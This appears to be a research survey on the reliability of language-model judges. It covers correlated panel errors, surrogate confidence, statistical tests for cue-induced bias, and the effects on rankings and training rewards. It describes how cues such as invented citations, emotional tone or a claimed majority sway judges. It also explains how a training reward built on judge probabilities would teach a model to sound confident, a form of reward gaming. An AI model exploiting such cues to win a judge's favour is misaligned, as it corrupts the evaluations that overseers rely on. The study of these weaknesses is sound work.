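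Disagreement among judges is a moderately good guide to mistakes. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) tested panels of 5 to 17 judges on five benchmarks. When an item the majority got wrong was compared with one it got right, disagreement, measured by entropy, was higher on the wrong one 52 to 74% of the time, depending on the benchmark (chance is 50%). The paper's own risk score, which also uses signals such as each judge's reaction to swapped answers, raised this to 63 to 79%. But the score needs token probabilities, so it doesn't work on a panel that returns only verdicts.

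### Why nine votes can be worth fewer than two

Panels are attractive because independent errors tend to cancel out, but judges often make the same errors. Suppose that each of $k$ judges' errors has variance $\sigma^2$ and that the errors of any two judges have correlation $\rho$. The average error then has variance

$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{k^2}\bigl[k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2\bigr] = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\bigl[1+(k-1)\rho\bigr]$$

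The average of $n$ independent judges would have variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

For nine judges and a correlation of 0.5, this is 9/5, or 1.8. Adding more judges would hardly help, because this value cannot exceed $1/\rho = 2$.

Three studies used this formula on real panels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used pairs of answers with known preferences. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check labels for e-commerce.

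| Panel | Votes | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 judge configurations | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Some correlation between judges' errors is inevitable because every judge makes more mistakes on hard items, but difficulty explains little of the correlation in Kohli's data. Even after allowing for items that divided human annotators, a panel of independent judges would have been about 94% accurate. The actual panel reached 72.0%, barely above its best member's 71.8%.

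Choosing models from different companies doesn't necessarily make their errors less correlated. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and still 0.34 across families. Hossain and colleagues found 0.42 between frontier models from different providers and 0.40 between Gemini models. The correlation between a frontier model and a small open one was only 0.07, but adding small models didn't necessarily make the panel more accurate. A majority vote of the three frontier models in the table's last row was 93.3% accurate, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven.

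### Repeated calls and mixed panels

Calling one judge several times gives even less independent information about the right answer. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, formed juries by calling the same judge up to five times at temperature 0.7. On LLMBar, errors correlated across calls at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. Five calls were therefore equivalent to about 1.0 independent votes for Qwen3 judges and 1.3 to 1.4 for MiniMax judges.

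Predictions of the juries' accuracy on LLMBar were off by a median of 7.8 percentage points when they assumed independent votes, and by 0.8 points when they included the correlation between votes. The second error is small partly because the correlation was estimated from the same votes. In the paper's main example, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. Yang and colleagues present this as a disappointing gain, but five independent votes would have lowered the accuracy to 43%, because this judge was wrong more often than right.

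Juries of different models, run at temperature 0.1, also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. The lower correlations in the table suggest that adding a vote from a different model provides more information than repeating a call to the same one, but it still provides far less than an independent vote would.

For measuring confidence, however, a high correlation between repeated calls is a result and not a defect. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the judge is right on item $i$, and $\bar q$ its average over the test. With two possible verdicts and independent draws on each item, the chance that two calls disagree is, on average,

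$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} 2q_i(1-q_i) = 2(1-\rho)\,\bar q(1-\bar q)$$

This is at most $(1-\rho)/2$, which is under 3% for the Qwen3 judges and 17% for the MiniMax judges. The correlation is high because the judge rarely changes its verdict, and researchers repeat the prompt to find out how often it does. The correlation between different models doesn't show how often a judge changes its verdict.

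### Sampling noise and the quality of the judges

More questions reduce sampling noise, but they don't show how good the judges are. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, separate these two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a judge labels a good answer GOOD with probability $a$ and a bad one GOOD with probability $b$. A model that gives a share $\pi$ of good answers then receives the label GOOD at a rate of

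$$\gamma = b + (a-b)\pi$$

Suppose a judge labels good answers GOOD with probability $a = 0.9$ and bad answers GOOD with probability $b = 0.2$. If 60% of model X's answers and 65% of model Y's are good, the expected rates of GOOD labels are 62% for X and 65.5% for Y. These rates rank the models correctly, as they will for any judge with $a > b$, provided that $a$ and $b$ are the same for every model.

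A biased judge violates that condition. If the judge favors X's style, so that $a$ is 0.95 and $b$ is 0.35 for X alone, X scores 71% and overtakes Y. A second judge with the same bias would agree with the first. With three or more score levels, the true order can be impossible to recover even when a judge treats all models alike.

Vossler and colleagues built a statistical model that allows for unknown judge quality and compared its 95% intervals for model rankings with ordinary bootstrap intervals. They deliberately used two imperfect judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. On GPQA, a set of science questions, the bootstrap intervals contained a model's true rank 56% of the time and the new intervals 89%. On Omni-MATH, a mathematics benchmark, the figures were 37% and 74%, so even the new, wider intervals were too narrow.

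### When agreement is a shared mistake

In Kohli's study, nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and 90.9% of those verdicts matched the majority of 100 human annotators. On the remaining items, the panel was right about 63% of the time, so disagreement identified the harder items. Nine judges whose errors were independent would almost never all make the same mistake, but 29 of the unanimous verdicts were wrong.

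*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026), from the company Squoosh, reports a more extreme case, in which language-model judges predicted which of two web page designs had won a real test with customers. Judges with different models or prompts agreed closely with one another (a kappa of 0.74 to 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but hardly at all with the outcomes (about 0.2). In a test on new data, a panel of Gemini 3 Flash votes was unanimous in 33 cases. It was right in 76% of them, while always choosing the new design would have been right in 94%. The sample is small, but 31 of the 33 cases had also come up in an earlier run, and the verdict was the same in all 31.

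A cue in the prompt can make judges agree more. Suppose five of nine judges prefer answer A, but eight prefer it when the prompt includes a claim that most experts do. Someone who saw only the second result would think the panel was confident, and would have to compare it with the first to see the bias.

A panel can be more sensitive to a cue than a single judge at temperature zero. The judges have different margins on the same item, so a cue too weak to flip one judge's verdict may flip the verdicts of two or three others. The result describes the panel, and it applies to the judge under study only if that judge reacts like the others.

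Panels are better at exposing a bias that differs from judge to judge, such as a preference for one's own answers. In *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten models judged their own and one another's answers. The scores they gave their own answers ranged from 21% below to 56% above the average score from the other judges. This check requires no human labels, but it would miss a preference that all the judges share.

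*UDA* then trains a correction that pulls every judge towards the consensus. The average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method could reinforce a bias held by most of the judges. After such training, agreement between judges is useless as a sign of confidence, because the training itself produces the agreement. Using agreement to estimate a judge's confidence has a different aim from the ensemble remedy for overconfidence described earlier, which uses other judges' confidence to reach a better verdict.

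### Borrowing another model's probabilities

A surrogate is an open model whose probabilities are used in place of a closed model's. The idea comes from Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*. They had GPT-4 answer questions from twelve multiple-choice datasets and estimated its confidence in each answer using the probability that Llama 2 70B gave to its own answer to the same question.

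The table's first column of figures gives GPT-4's accuracy on its most confident answers, averaged over every possible cutoff. The second gives the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Source of confidence | Average accuracy | Correct answer ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 73.5% | 50% |
| GPT-4's stated confidence | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| Llama 2's probability | 82.1% | 65.7% |
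| Stated confidence from repeated samples | 82.8% | 71.9% |
| Stated confidence and Llama 2 | 83.4% | 69.9% |
| Repeated samples and Llama 2 | 84.6% | 74.1% |

On its own, the surrogate was only slightly better than asking GPT-4 for its confidence. It was more useful for breaking ties, since GPT-4 stated a confidence of 0.9 on half the questions. Giving Llama 2's probability a weight of 0.1% raised the average accuracy to 83.0%.

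The method works because models tend to find the same questions hard. It does not even use GPT-4's answer to compute the confidence, which would be a serious problem for a judge. If the judge picks B and the surrogate gives A a probability of 0.95, this method reports 95% confidence in B. A researcher should instead read the surrogate's probability for the judge's own verdict, here 0.05. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) does this for whole answers by computing how surprising the second model finds the first model's text:

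$$\text{CMP} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_v(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Bigr)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $p_v$ is the second model's probability. For a single-token verdict, the formula reduces to $1/p_v$, which is 20 in this example.

Recent tests of surrogates involve AI agents, not judges. In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) used open models as surrogates to check the code and tool calls of other models. On 139 solutions to coding problems, the surrogate's probability ranked a correct solution above a wrong one 82.5% of the time, compared with 59.8% for the original model's stated confidence. The surrogate also beat repeated sampling for two agents that produced the same call 94 to 96% of the time, but it did not clearly beat it for agents whose calls varied more.

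One comparison used the same model, Qwen3-32B, to estimate confidence in two ways. Asking it whether an action was correct and reading its probability of YES did better than asking it for a number from 0 to 100, by 9 to 18 percentage points on five of six datasets. Some of the surrogate's advantage therefore comes simply from access to probabilities.

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) had less success. It used Qwen3.8-27B as a surrogate to calculate how probable an agent's actions were, but the probabilities were poor at separating successes from failures. The surrogate had no access to the hidden reasoning of many closed models, and it would have the same problem with a closed reasoning judge.

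### Whether a surrogate reacts to the same cue

All of these tests measure how well a surrogate predicts mistakes. Studying bias requires knowing whether the surrogate's probability changes when the judge's does, and no one seems to have published a test of this on closed judges.

The October study by Lukassen and colleagues gives reasons to doubt estimates made this way. Claimed majorities changed about four times as many verdicts from Perplexity Decider as from Qwen3.8-27B, the model it is built on. A surrogate can also miss a bias. Padding the better answer biased all five language-model judges of 2026 but only three of the eight typed decision models. An older surrogate might react in the opposite direction, since GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding and the judges of 2026 penalise it.

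A surrogate is more useful for choosing test items, because different judges tend to change their verdicts on the same prompts. A researcher can run the surrogate on a large pool of items without any cue and select those on which it is close to a tie, where a cue is easiest to detect. The researcher then tests the closed judge on those items with and without the cue. This measures the effect from the closed judge's own verdicts, so a poor surrogate wastes calls but doesn't make an unbiased judge look biased. Estimating the average effect still requires a random sample of the other items.

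The surrogate's shifts can also supplement the judge's verdicts. Let $s_i$ and $\hat s_i$ be the surrogate's probabilities without and with the cue on all $N$ items, and let the judge see a random sample $S$ of $n$ items. The estimate of the judge's average shift is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat s_i-s_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}\bigl[(\hat v_i-v_i)-(\hat s_i-s_i)\bigr]$$

The second term corrects for the surrogate's errors, so the estimate is right on average even if the surrogate reacts to the cue in the wrong direction. If the judge samples its verdicts, a surrogate only slightly reduces the number of calls needed, because it cannot predict the random part of a single verdict. In the earlier invented case with $w = 0.20$ and $\tau = 0.20$, a surrogate whose shifts matched the judge's would reduce the variance per item from 0.24 to 0.20, so the same precision would take a sixth fewer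 calls. A surrogate whose shifts are unrelated to the judge's would make the estimate noisier than one based on the verdicts alone.

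## Testing for bias with verdicts alone

Panels and surrogates can help choose test items, but evidence that a cue biases a particular judge has to come from that judge's own verdicts. Collecting those verdicts takes a few calls per item. It is harder to tell which verdict flips the cue caused and which would have happened anyway, and to know what to conclude when the cue seems to change nothing.

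### Building the test

For example, a researcher could test a judge with two answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?", one of them clearly better, and use a claim about what most readers prefer as the cue. The researcher would send six prompts, all with the same question and answers.

| Prompt | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Original | Baseline verdict |
| Original, sent again | Flips that need no cause |
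| "Most readers prefer" the better answer | Effect of the cue on the better answer |
| "Most readers prefer" the worse answer | Effect of the cue on the worse answer |
| Neutral sentence about the better answer | Effect of adding any sentence |
| Neutral sentence about the worse answer | The same, on the other answer |

The better answer should come first in half of the items, and the calls to the judge should be made in random order. Each verdict is then compared only with other verdicts on the same item.

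The neutral sentence should be similar to the cue in length and position. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) uses a stricter control, comparing each targeted word substitution with 20 random ones of the same length in the same part of the text. But its measure can miss large effects. It counts an item as a win if the targeted substitution flips the verdict more often than the random ones do on average, and it looks for wins on more than 55% of items. An item whose verdict stays the same can never be a win, so a cue that flips 40% of verdicts would fall short of 55% even if the random substitutions flipped none. Subtracting the random flip rate from the targeted flip rate avoids this problem.

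### Robustness, consistency and excess

Lukassen and colleagues compare every later verdict with the first verdict on the original prompt. The robustness rate, RR, is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the cue is present. With CR for the consistency rate on exact repeats, the excess is

$$E = (1-\text{RR}) - (1-\text{CR}) = \text{CR} - \text{RR}$$

If 14 of 100 verdicts change under the cue and 9 change on repetition, the robustness rate (RR) is 0.86, the consistency rate (CR) is 0.91 and the excess is 0.05. The cue therefore accounts for about 5 of the 14 changes.

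The true figure is probably a little higher, because a random flip can undo a flip that the cue caused. If the cue flips a share $q$ of the verdicts and chance independently flips a share $r$, then $E = q(1-2r)$. In the example, $q$ is 0.05/0.82, or about 0.06. Lukassen and colleagues leave out this correction because the cue and chance probably affect the same close calls, so their flips would not be independent.

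For a judge that samples one of two verdicts, the expected contribution of item $i$ to the excess is

$$(\hat p_i - p_i)(1-2p_i)$$

where $p_i$ and $\hat p_i$ are the verdict probabilities without and with the cue. This is never larger than the confidence shift itself, so the excess doesn't exaggerate. But it can miss a lot. On an exact tie the second factor is zero, and a cue that raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9 contributes nothing. A cue that raises it from 0.7 to 0.9 contributes −0.08, because a surer judge changes its verdict less often.

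Also sending the prompt with the cue twice, and subtracting the average of the two repetition rates, fixes this. The expected excess is then the mean squared confidence shift, as in the rewording tests, and the two cases contribute 0.16 and 0.04.

### Flips and direction

The 14 changed verdicts in the example could be split seven for and seven against the answer with the cue, or twelve for and two against. The excess is 5 points in both cases, but the signed shift is zero in the first and 10 points in the second. A study should report both the excess and the signed shift, to show whether a cue makes the judge's verdicts erratic or biases them towards one answer.

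Yin found a case of the first kind. Presenting LLMBar pairs in Chinese or in a mixture of languages changed 10.7 to 14.4% of the judges' verdicts. Some of these changes are noise, but Yin did not repeat the English prompts to measure how many. When the same judges compared an English answer with its Chinese translation and didn't call a tie, they chose the Chinese version more often, which is evidence against a preference for English.

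When a judge has a neutral option, the test should count verdict changes by direction. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) added noise to texts and tested whether the number of verdicts that changed from neutral to biased differed from the number that changed the other way. The paper treats the judge's verdict on the clean text as a baseline that removes the judge's inconsistency, but a single clean run can't do that because it also contains random flips.

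### Could it be chance?

If a cue has no effect, a prompt that contains it is equivalent to another copy of the original, so the repeat and altered verdicts are interchangeable. The within-item permutation test relies on this. For each item, software randomly picks which verdict to treat as the repeat, then recomputes the excess over the whole test. Lukassen and colleagues do this 10,000 times. The p-value is essentially the share of these shuffles in which the excess is at least as large, in either direction, as the observed one. An item with four versions of the cue has five verdicts to draw from, so related prompts are not counted as independent evidence.

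In the example, suppose four items change both under the cue and on repetition. Then ten change only under the cue and five only on repetition. The test's p-value is the probability that 15 fair coin tosses split ten to five or more unevenly, which is 30%. An excess of 5 points on 100 items is therefore weak evidence. With 1,000 items and the same proportions, the p-value is below 0.0001.

McNemar's test instead checks whether significantly more verdicts flip one way than the other. A split of twelve to two has a p-value of 0.013, so the test can detect a one-sided cue that the excess misses on the same 100 items. It does not detect an effect when the split is seven to seven.

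McNemar's test assumes independent pairs. Yin's version treats the two answer orders of each item as separate pairs, giving 838 comparisons from 419 items, so its p-values are probably too small.

Confidence intervals should also account for the pairing. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide on job, loan and university applications, each in two versions that differed in one attribute. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, and McNemar's test gave a p-value below one in a million. The reported 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 7.0 points because the team used a formula for two independent samples. The p-value implies a paired interval of roughly 2.2 to 5.2 points. The same formula probably explains why 17 of the 52 biases they detected have intervals that include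 zero.

### Many tests and small effects

Testing five judges for twelve biases takes 60 tests, and about three would be significant at the 5% level even if no cue had any effect. The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false finding to 5% by dividing the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0008 here.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of findings that are false. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank $k$ at which the p-value is at most $0.05k/m$, and accepts the first $k$ results as findings. If ten tests give 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.03 and six values above 0.05, Bonferroni accepts one result and Benjamini–Hochberg accepts three.

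Neither correction shows whether an effect is big enough to matter. When a typed decision model almost never changes its verdict by chance, even a handful of flips can be significant. In the October study, 81 of 88 combinations of such a model and a cue were significant after correction. Lukassen and colleagues also set a smallest effect of interest, 5 changed verdicts in 100, and reported a bias only if the whole 95% interval of the excess was above it. Only 43 combinations met this criterion. The example with 1,000 items remains unclear under this rule because its interval, 2.6 to 7.4, includes 5.

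The right threshold depends on how the verdicts will be used, and researchers should choose it before they see the results. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that they chose their threshold, a change of 0.02 in agreement, after testing their first judge.

### How the judges of 2026 do

The table gives the excess per 100 verdicts for the five language-model judges from 2026 in the October study, with GPT-4o from 2024 for comparison.

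| Cue | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone, on either answer | 38 | 29 | 31 | 35 | 35 | 30 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | 29 | 31 | 35 | 29 | 26 | 14 |
| Invented citation on the worse answer | 32 | 14 | 9 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Padding on the better answer | 19 | 14 | 13 | 10 | 17 | 4 |
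| Padding on the worse answer | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claimed majority for the worse answer | 1 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Answers swapped | 3 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 21 |
| Neutral note | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 4 |

Position bias has almost disappeared in newer judges. Swapping the answers gave an excess of 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but at most 6 for the newer judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) likewise found an average position bias of only 0.02 across three Anthropic judges. However, the intervals in the October study run from 2 to 10 for Qwen and from 2 to 9 for Haiku, so either could still have a position bias above the 5-point threshold.

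Tone has as large an effect as before. Nearly all the verdicts it flipped came from rewriting the better answer, which lowered that answer's share of the verdicts by 55 to 77 percentage points. Some rewrites flipped almost every judge's verdict and others almost none, so some of them probably changed more than the tone.

The newer judges penalized padding, which lowered the better answer's share by 10 to 19 points. The direction of length bias varies between judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five judges preferred expanded answers, Claude preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. *Reliability without Validity* found a length bias below 0.011 in all 21 judges, but it used a different measure and a single rubric. Anyone who relies on a judge should test it for length bias on material like their own.

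### Why robustness alone misleads

Ranking judges by robustness alone favours those that rarely flip by chance.

| Judge | Change | Robustness | Consistency | Excess per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Answers swapped | 0.85 | 0.91 | 6 |
| Clef | Answers swapped | 0.86 | 1.00 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Neutral note | 0.89 | 0.91 | 2 |
| Kev | Neutral note | 0.95 | 1.00 | 5 |

In both pairs, the judge with the higher robustness rate has the larger excess. The median typed decision model beats the median language-model judge of 2026 on eight of eleven tests by robustness but on only three by excess.

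The excess is also imperfect, because noise makes it too small. Clef and Qwen changed about the same share of verdicts after the swap, and their excesses differ only because Qwen flipped more often on repetition. Qwen's position bias may therefore be closer to Clef's than the excesses of 6 and 14 suggest.

### Where to put the cue

A judge biased against a cue looks accurate if the cue always appears in the worse answer. The table shows judges' accuracy before and after an invented citation is added.

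| Judge | No citation | On the worse answer | On the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median typed decision model | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Median language-model judge of 2026 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.27 |

The examples in CALM place citations on the worse answer. Someone who tested only this placement would conclude that citations improve the median decision model by 15 points, but placing them on the better answer worsens it by 25.

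Accuracy for the two placements of the citation needs to be reported in separate rows, because averaging them can hide the bias. GPT-6.1 Sol's average accuracy is 0.605 with a citation and 0.59 without one, even though the citation largely determines its verdicts.

By the same reasoning, the majority test is incomplete, because its claim always favoured the worse answer. A judge that overreacts against popular opinion would do well on that test, and only a claim in favour of the better answer would reveal the problem.

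### Explanations are no substitute

*The Silent Judge*, from September 2025, is evidence against relying on a judge's explanations to find bias. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each compared 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a set of plain-language explanations, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. Every text carried a label, such as "new" (2025) or "old" (1950), and the researchers then swapped the labels. Swapping them changed some verdicts, but none of the judges' explanations mentioned a label. On ELI5, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labeled new and 42% when it was labeled old. On the stories, the rate at which Gemini chose the first text shifted by 22 percentage points when the researchers swapped "human" and "LLM".

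A few details weaken the result without overturning it. On factual questions, an answer from 1950 may well be out of date, so a preference for the new one isn't entirely a bias. The paper defines its "verdict shift rate" as the share of verdicts that flip but calculates the signed shift, in which opposite flips cancel, so the true share could be higher. With 100 pairs, a shift of five points can't reach significance even if every flip goes the same way. All four comparisons between "LLM" and "unknown" shifted by four or five points, so the order of the last two sources in the paper's ranking (expert, human, LLM, unknown) is poorly supported.

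*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with six judges, found that judges often, but not always, leave the labels out of their explanations. Qwen3-235B mentioned labels about the author's education in 76% of its ELI5 explanations. On the stories it mentioned them in only 13%, although swapping them shifted its choices by 74 points. It mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its ELI5 explanations, where the shift was only 3 points. A label can therefore affect a judge's choices without being mentioned, and a mention doesn't prove that the label had an effect.

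In an example from Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected a loan application from a Caucasian janitor with an income of $156,564, calling the income suspiciously high for the job. It approved the same application when the applicant was African American, calling the income strong. Each explanation is plausible by itself, and only comparing them reveals the problem. The definition of an unbiased judge in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) therefore requires both the verdict and the explanation to stay the same when an irrelevant cue changes.

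### What a null result permits

A test that finds no significant effect may simply have been too small. For McNemar's test at the 5% level, the smallest signed shift that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is about

$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs and $d$ is the share of verdicts that flip in either direction. If 20% flip, 200 pairs can detect a shift of 8.9 points and 1,600 pairs a shift of 3.1, which matches the table that Arcuschin and colleagues publish. Correcting for many tests raises the second figure to 4.6 at a threshold of 0.001. In the running example, with 100 items and 14 flips, the limit is 10.5 points.

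Small studies of judges often don't account for this limit. On three of the four tasks that Bellibatlu and colleagues used, 36 of the 68 results came from tests too weak to detect an effect of the reported size. A small estimate from such a test doesn't show that the effect is small.

Showing that an effect is small requires an equivalence test. The usual method runs two one-sided tests, one against the hypothesis that the shift is at least $\delta$ and one against the hypothesis that it is at most $-\delta$. Rejecting both at the 5% level is the same as finding the 90% interval entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. For example, if 22 of 400 verdicts flip towards the cue and 18 flip away from it, the signed shift is 1 percentage point, with a 90% interval from −1.6 to 3.6. This rules out a shift of 5 points in either direction, but not a shift of 3 points towards the cue.

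Researchers can also report the tightest margin that their data support, here 3.6 points, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does for a different kind of measurement. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) cautions that a margin calculated from the data excludes effects larger than itself but doesn't establish that the remaining ones are negligible. If the margin is wider than the largest effect one would be willing to ignore, the result is inconclusive.

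With a margin of 5 points chosen in advance, the 400-item study could show that the cue shifts this judge's verdicts by less than 5 points on such items at these settings, but not that the judge's confidence is unaffected. At temperature zero, the cue could lower every probability without flipping a verdict if no item is close enough to a tie, and the equivalence test would then pass even with a margin of zero.

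If a judge samples at temperature 1, its expected verdict shift equals its average confidence shift, so the 5-point margin applies to both. But large shifts in opposite directions can still average out to nearly zero. With repeats in both conditions, the excess estimates the mean squared shift, so it limits how large these shifts can be, but only loosely. Even if the excess is known to be below 0.02, the typical shift could be as large as $\sqrt{0.02}$, or about 0.14. Detecting a typical shift of 0.05 would require detecting an excess of 0.0025, which takes roughly 32,000 items with four calls each when the verdict probabilities are near 0.9.

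## What undetected shifts do to evaluation results

A shift that flips no verdicts doesn't change results that only count verdicts. It matters when people base a decision on the judge's probabilities, scores or stated confidence.

| Use of the judge | Only verdicts count | A probability or score counts |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | No effect | The average can move |
| Ranking of models | No effect | Models can change places if the cue affects them differently |
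| Sending doubtful cases for review | Does not apply | Different cases get reviewed |
| Training reward | No effect on those outputs | Training favours whatever raises the score |

### Pass rates and rankings

Suppose a safety judge running at temperature zero passes 380 of 400 replies, and a cue lowers the probability of SAFE by 0.05 on every reply but leaves it above one half for all 380. The pass rate is still 95%. But if the next version of the chatbot writes more borderline replies, the same cue will flip some verdicts. If the judge instead sampled at temperature 1, the cue would lower its expected pass rate by 5 points.

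A ranking based on verdicts also stays the same as long as no verdict flips. When a cue does flip verdicts, it can reverse the ranking even if it affects every reply equally. Suppose 80% of model X's replies pass and 78% of model Y's do, but 5% of X's replies pass only narrowly, compared with 1% of Y's. A cue that turns all the narrow passes into fails leaves X at 75% and Y at 77%.

A ranking based on average scores can change without any flips. Lowering every score by the same amount keeps the order, but a bias towards one model's style may change it. Afrin and Shihab note that a judge can keep answers in the right order while its probabilities become unusable. It is then unsafe to accept or reject the judge's verdicts by a fixed probability cutoff.

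### Deciding which verdicts to check

Suppose a company accepts verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.80 and has people review the rest. Of 1,000 verdicts, it accepts 800, and 40 of those are wrong. Two cues could affect these results as follows, without flipping any verdicts.

| Situation | Accepted | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 800 | 40 | 5.0% |
| Cue raises confidence in 100 doubtful verdicts, 35 of them wrong | 900 | 75 | 8.3% |
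| Cue lowers confidence in 400 correct verdicts | 400 | 40 | 10.0% |

Lower confidence sends more verdicts to the reviewers. If the drop mostly affects correct verdicts, it also raises the error rate among those the company still accepts. A single cue can raise confidence in some verdicts and lower it in others. For example, a claim that most readers prefer the worse answer can make the judge more confident when it has wrongly chosen that answer and less confident when it has correctly rejected it.

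### Training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to each prompt, software scores them, and training makes the better-scoring responses more likely. One common method compares the score $r_i$ of each of $K$ responses with the average of the others:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j$$

Training makes a response more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a judge calls all four responses to a prompt GOOD, with a probability of 0.70 for three of them and 0.85 for the fourth, which sounds more confident. If the reward is the verdict, all four get a 1 and the model learns nothing from the tone. If the reward is the probability, the confident response has an $A_i$ of +0.15 and the others have −0.05 each. Over thousands of prompts, the model would learn to sound confident.

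When training subtracts the average score of four responses, a cue in the judge's own prompt that raises all four scores equally cancels out. The original version of GRPO, a widely used training method, also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so small differences between responses can matter a lot. If three responses tie, the fourth gets practically the same advantage whether its tone raised its score above theirs by 0.15 or 0.001.

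Verdict-only rewards can become unsafe as training changes the responses. If a confident tone changes the judge's verdict on some borderline responses from BAD to GOOD, training will reward that tone from then on.

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that produces training rewards using a fast reward model and a slower reasoning judge. The reward model estimates how much better one response is than another and how far the pair lies from its training data. Unfamiliar pairs go to the judge, which picks the better response or declares a tie. The system gives the judge's choice a high confidence score, however sure the judge was. A shift in the judge's confidence therefore affects training only if it changes the judge's choice, while any shift in the reward model's estimate feeds into training.

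A cue that made an unfamiliar pair look familiar would stop it from being sent to the stronger judge, which could lower accuracy. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can ignore style, a leading reward model was right 46.6% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 78.9%.

### Correcting a rate with human labels

Counting verdicts gives a biased rate whenever the judge makes mistakes, with or without a cue. Human labels can correct this. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe outputs that the judge labels UNSAFE, and specificity is the share of safe outputs that it labels SAFE. The expected rate of UNSAFE verdicts follows the formula given earlier for GOOD labels, with sensitivity as $a$ and $1-\text{specificity}$ as $b$. Solving it for the true share of unsafe outputs, $\theta$, gives the corrected estimate:

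$$\hat\theta = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose 300 of 1,000 outputs are unsafe, and a judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 on a set of human-labelled outputs. It should flag 270 of the unsafe outputs and 70 of the safe ones, so the observed rate is 34%, and the formula returns the true rate of 30%.

Now suppose that the prompt used for the real evaluation mentions that low scores will get a model shut down, which lowers the judge's sensitivity to 0.80. The judge flags 240 unsafe outputs and the same 70 safe ones, so the observed rate is 31%. With the old sensitivity of 0.90, the formula returns (0.31 + 0.90 − 1)/0.80, or 26%. This corrected estimate is further from the true rate of 30% than the uncorrected 31%, which is close only because the false alarms roughly offset the missed cases.

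The remedy takes little work because the human labels are still valid. The researcher reruns the judge on the labelled outputs with the prompt from the real evaluation, finds a sensitivity of 0.80 and gets the correct 30%. A shift that flips no verdicts does not require this step, because it leaves sensitivity and specificity unchanged.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which appeared at ICML 2026, add confidence intervals to this correction. Let $r$ be the observed rate on $n$ outputs, $s$ the sensitivity measured on $m_1$ unsafe outputs, and $c$ the specificity measured on $m_0$ safe ones. Apart from small-sample adjustments, the standard error is

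$$\text{SE}(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{s+c-1}\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\frac{c(1-c)}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}$$

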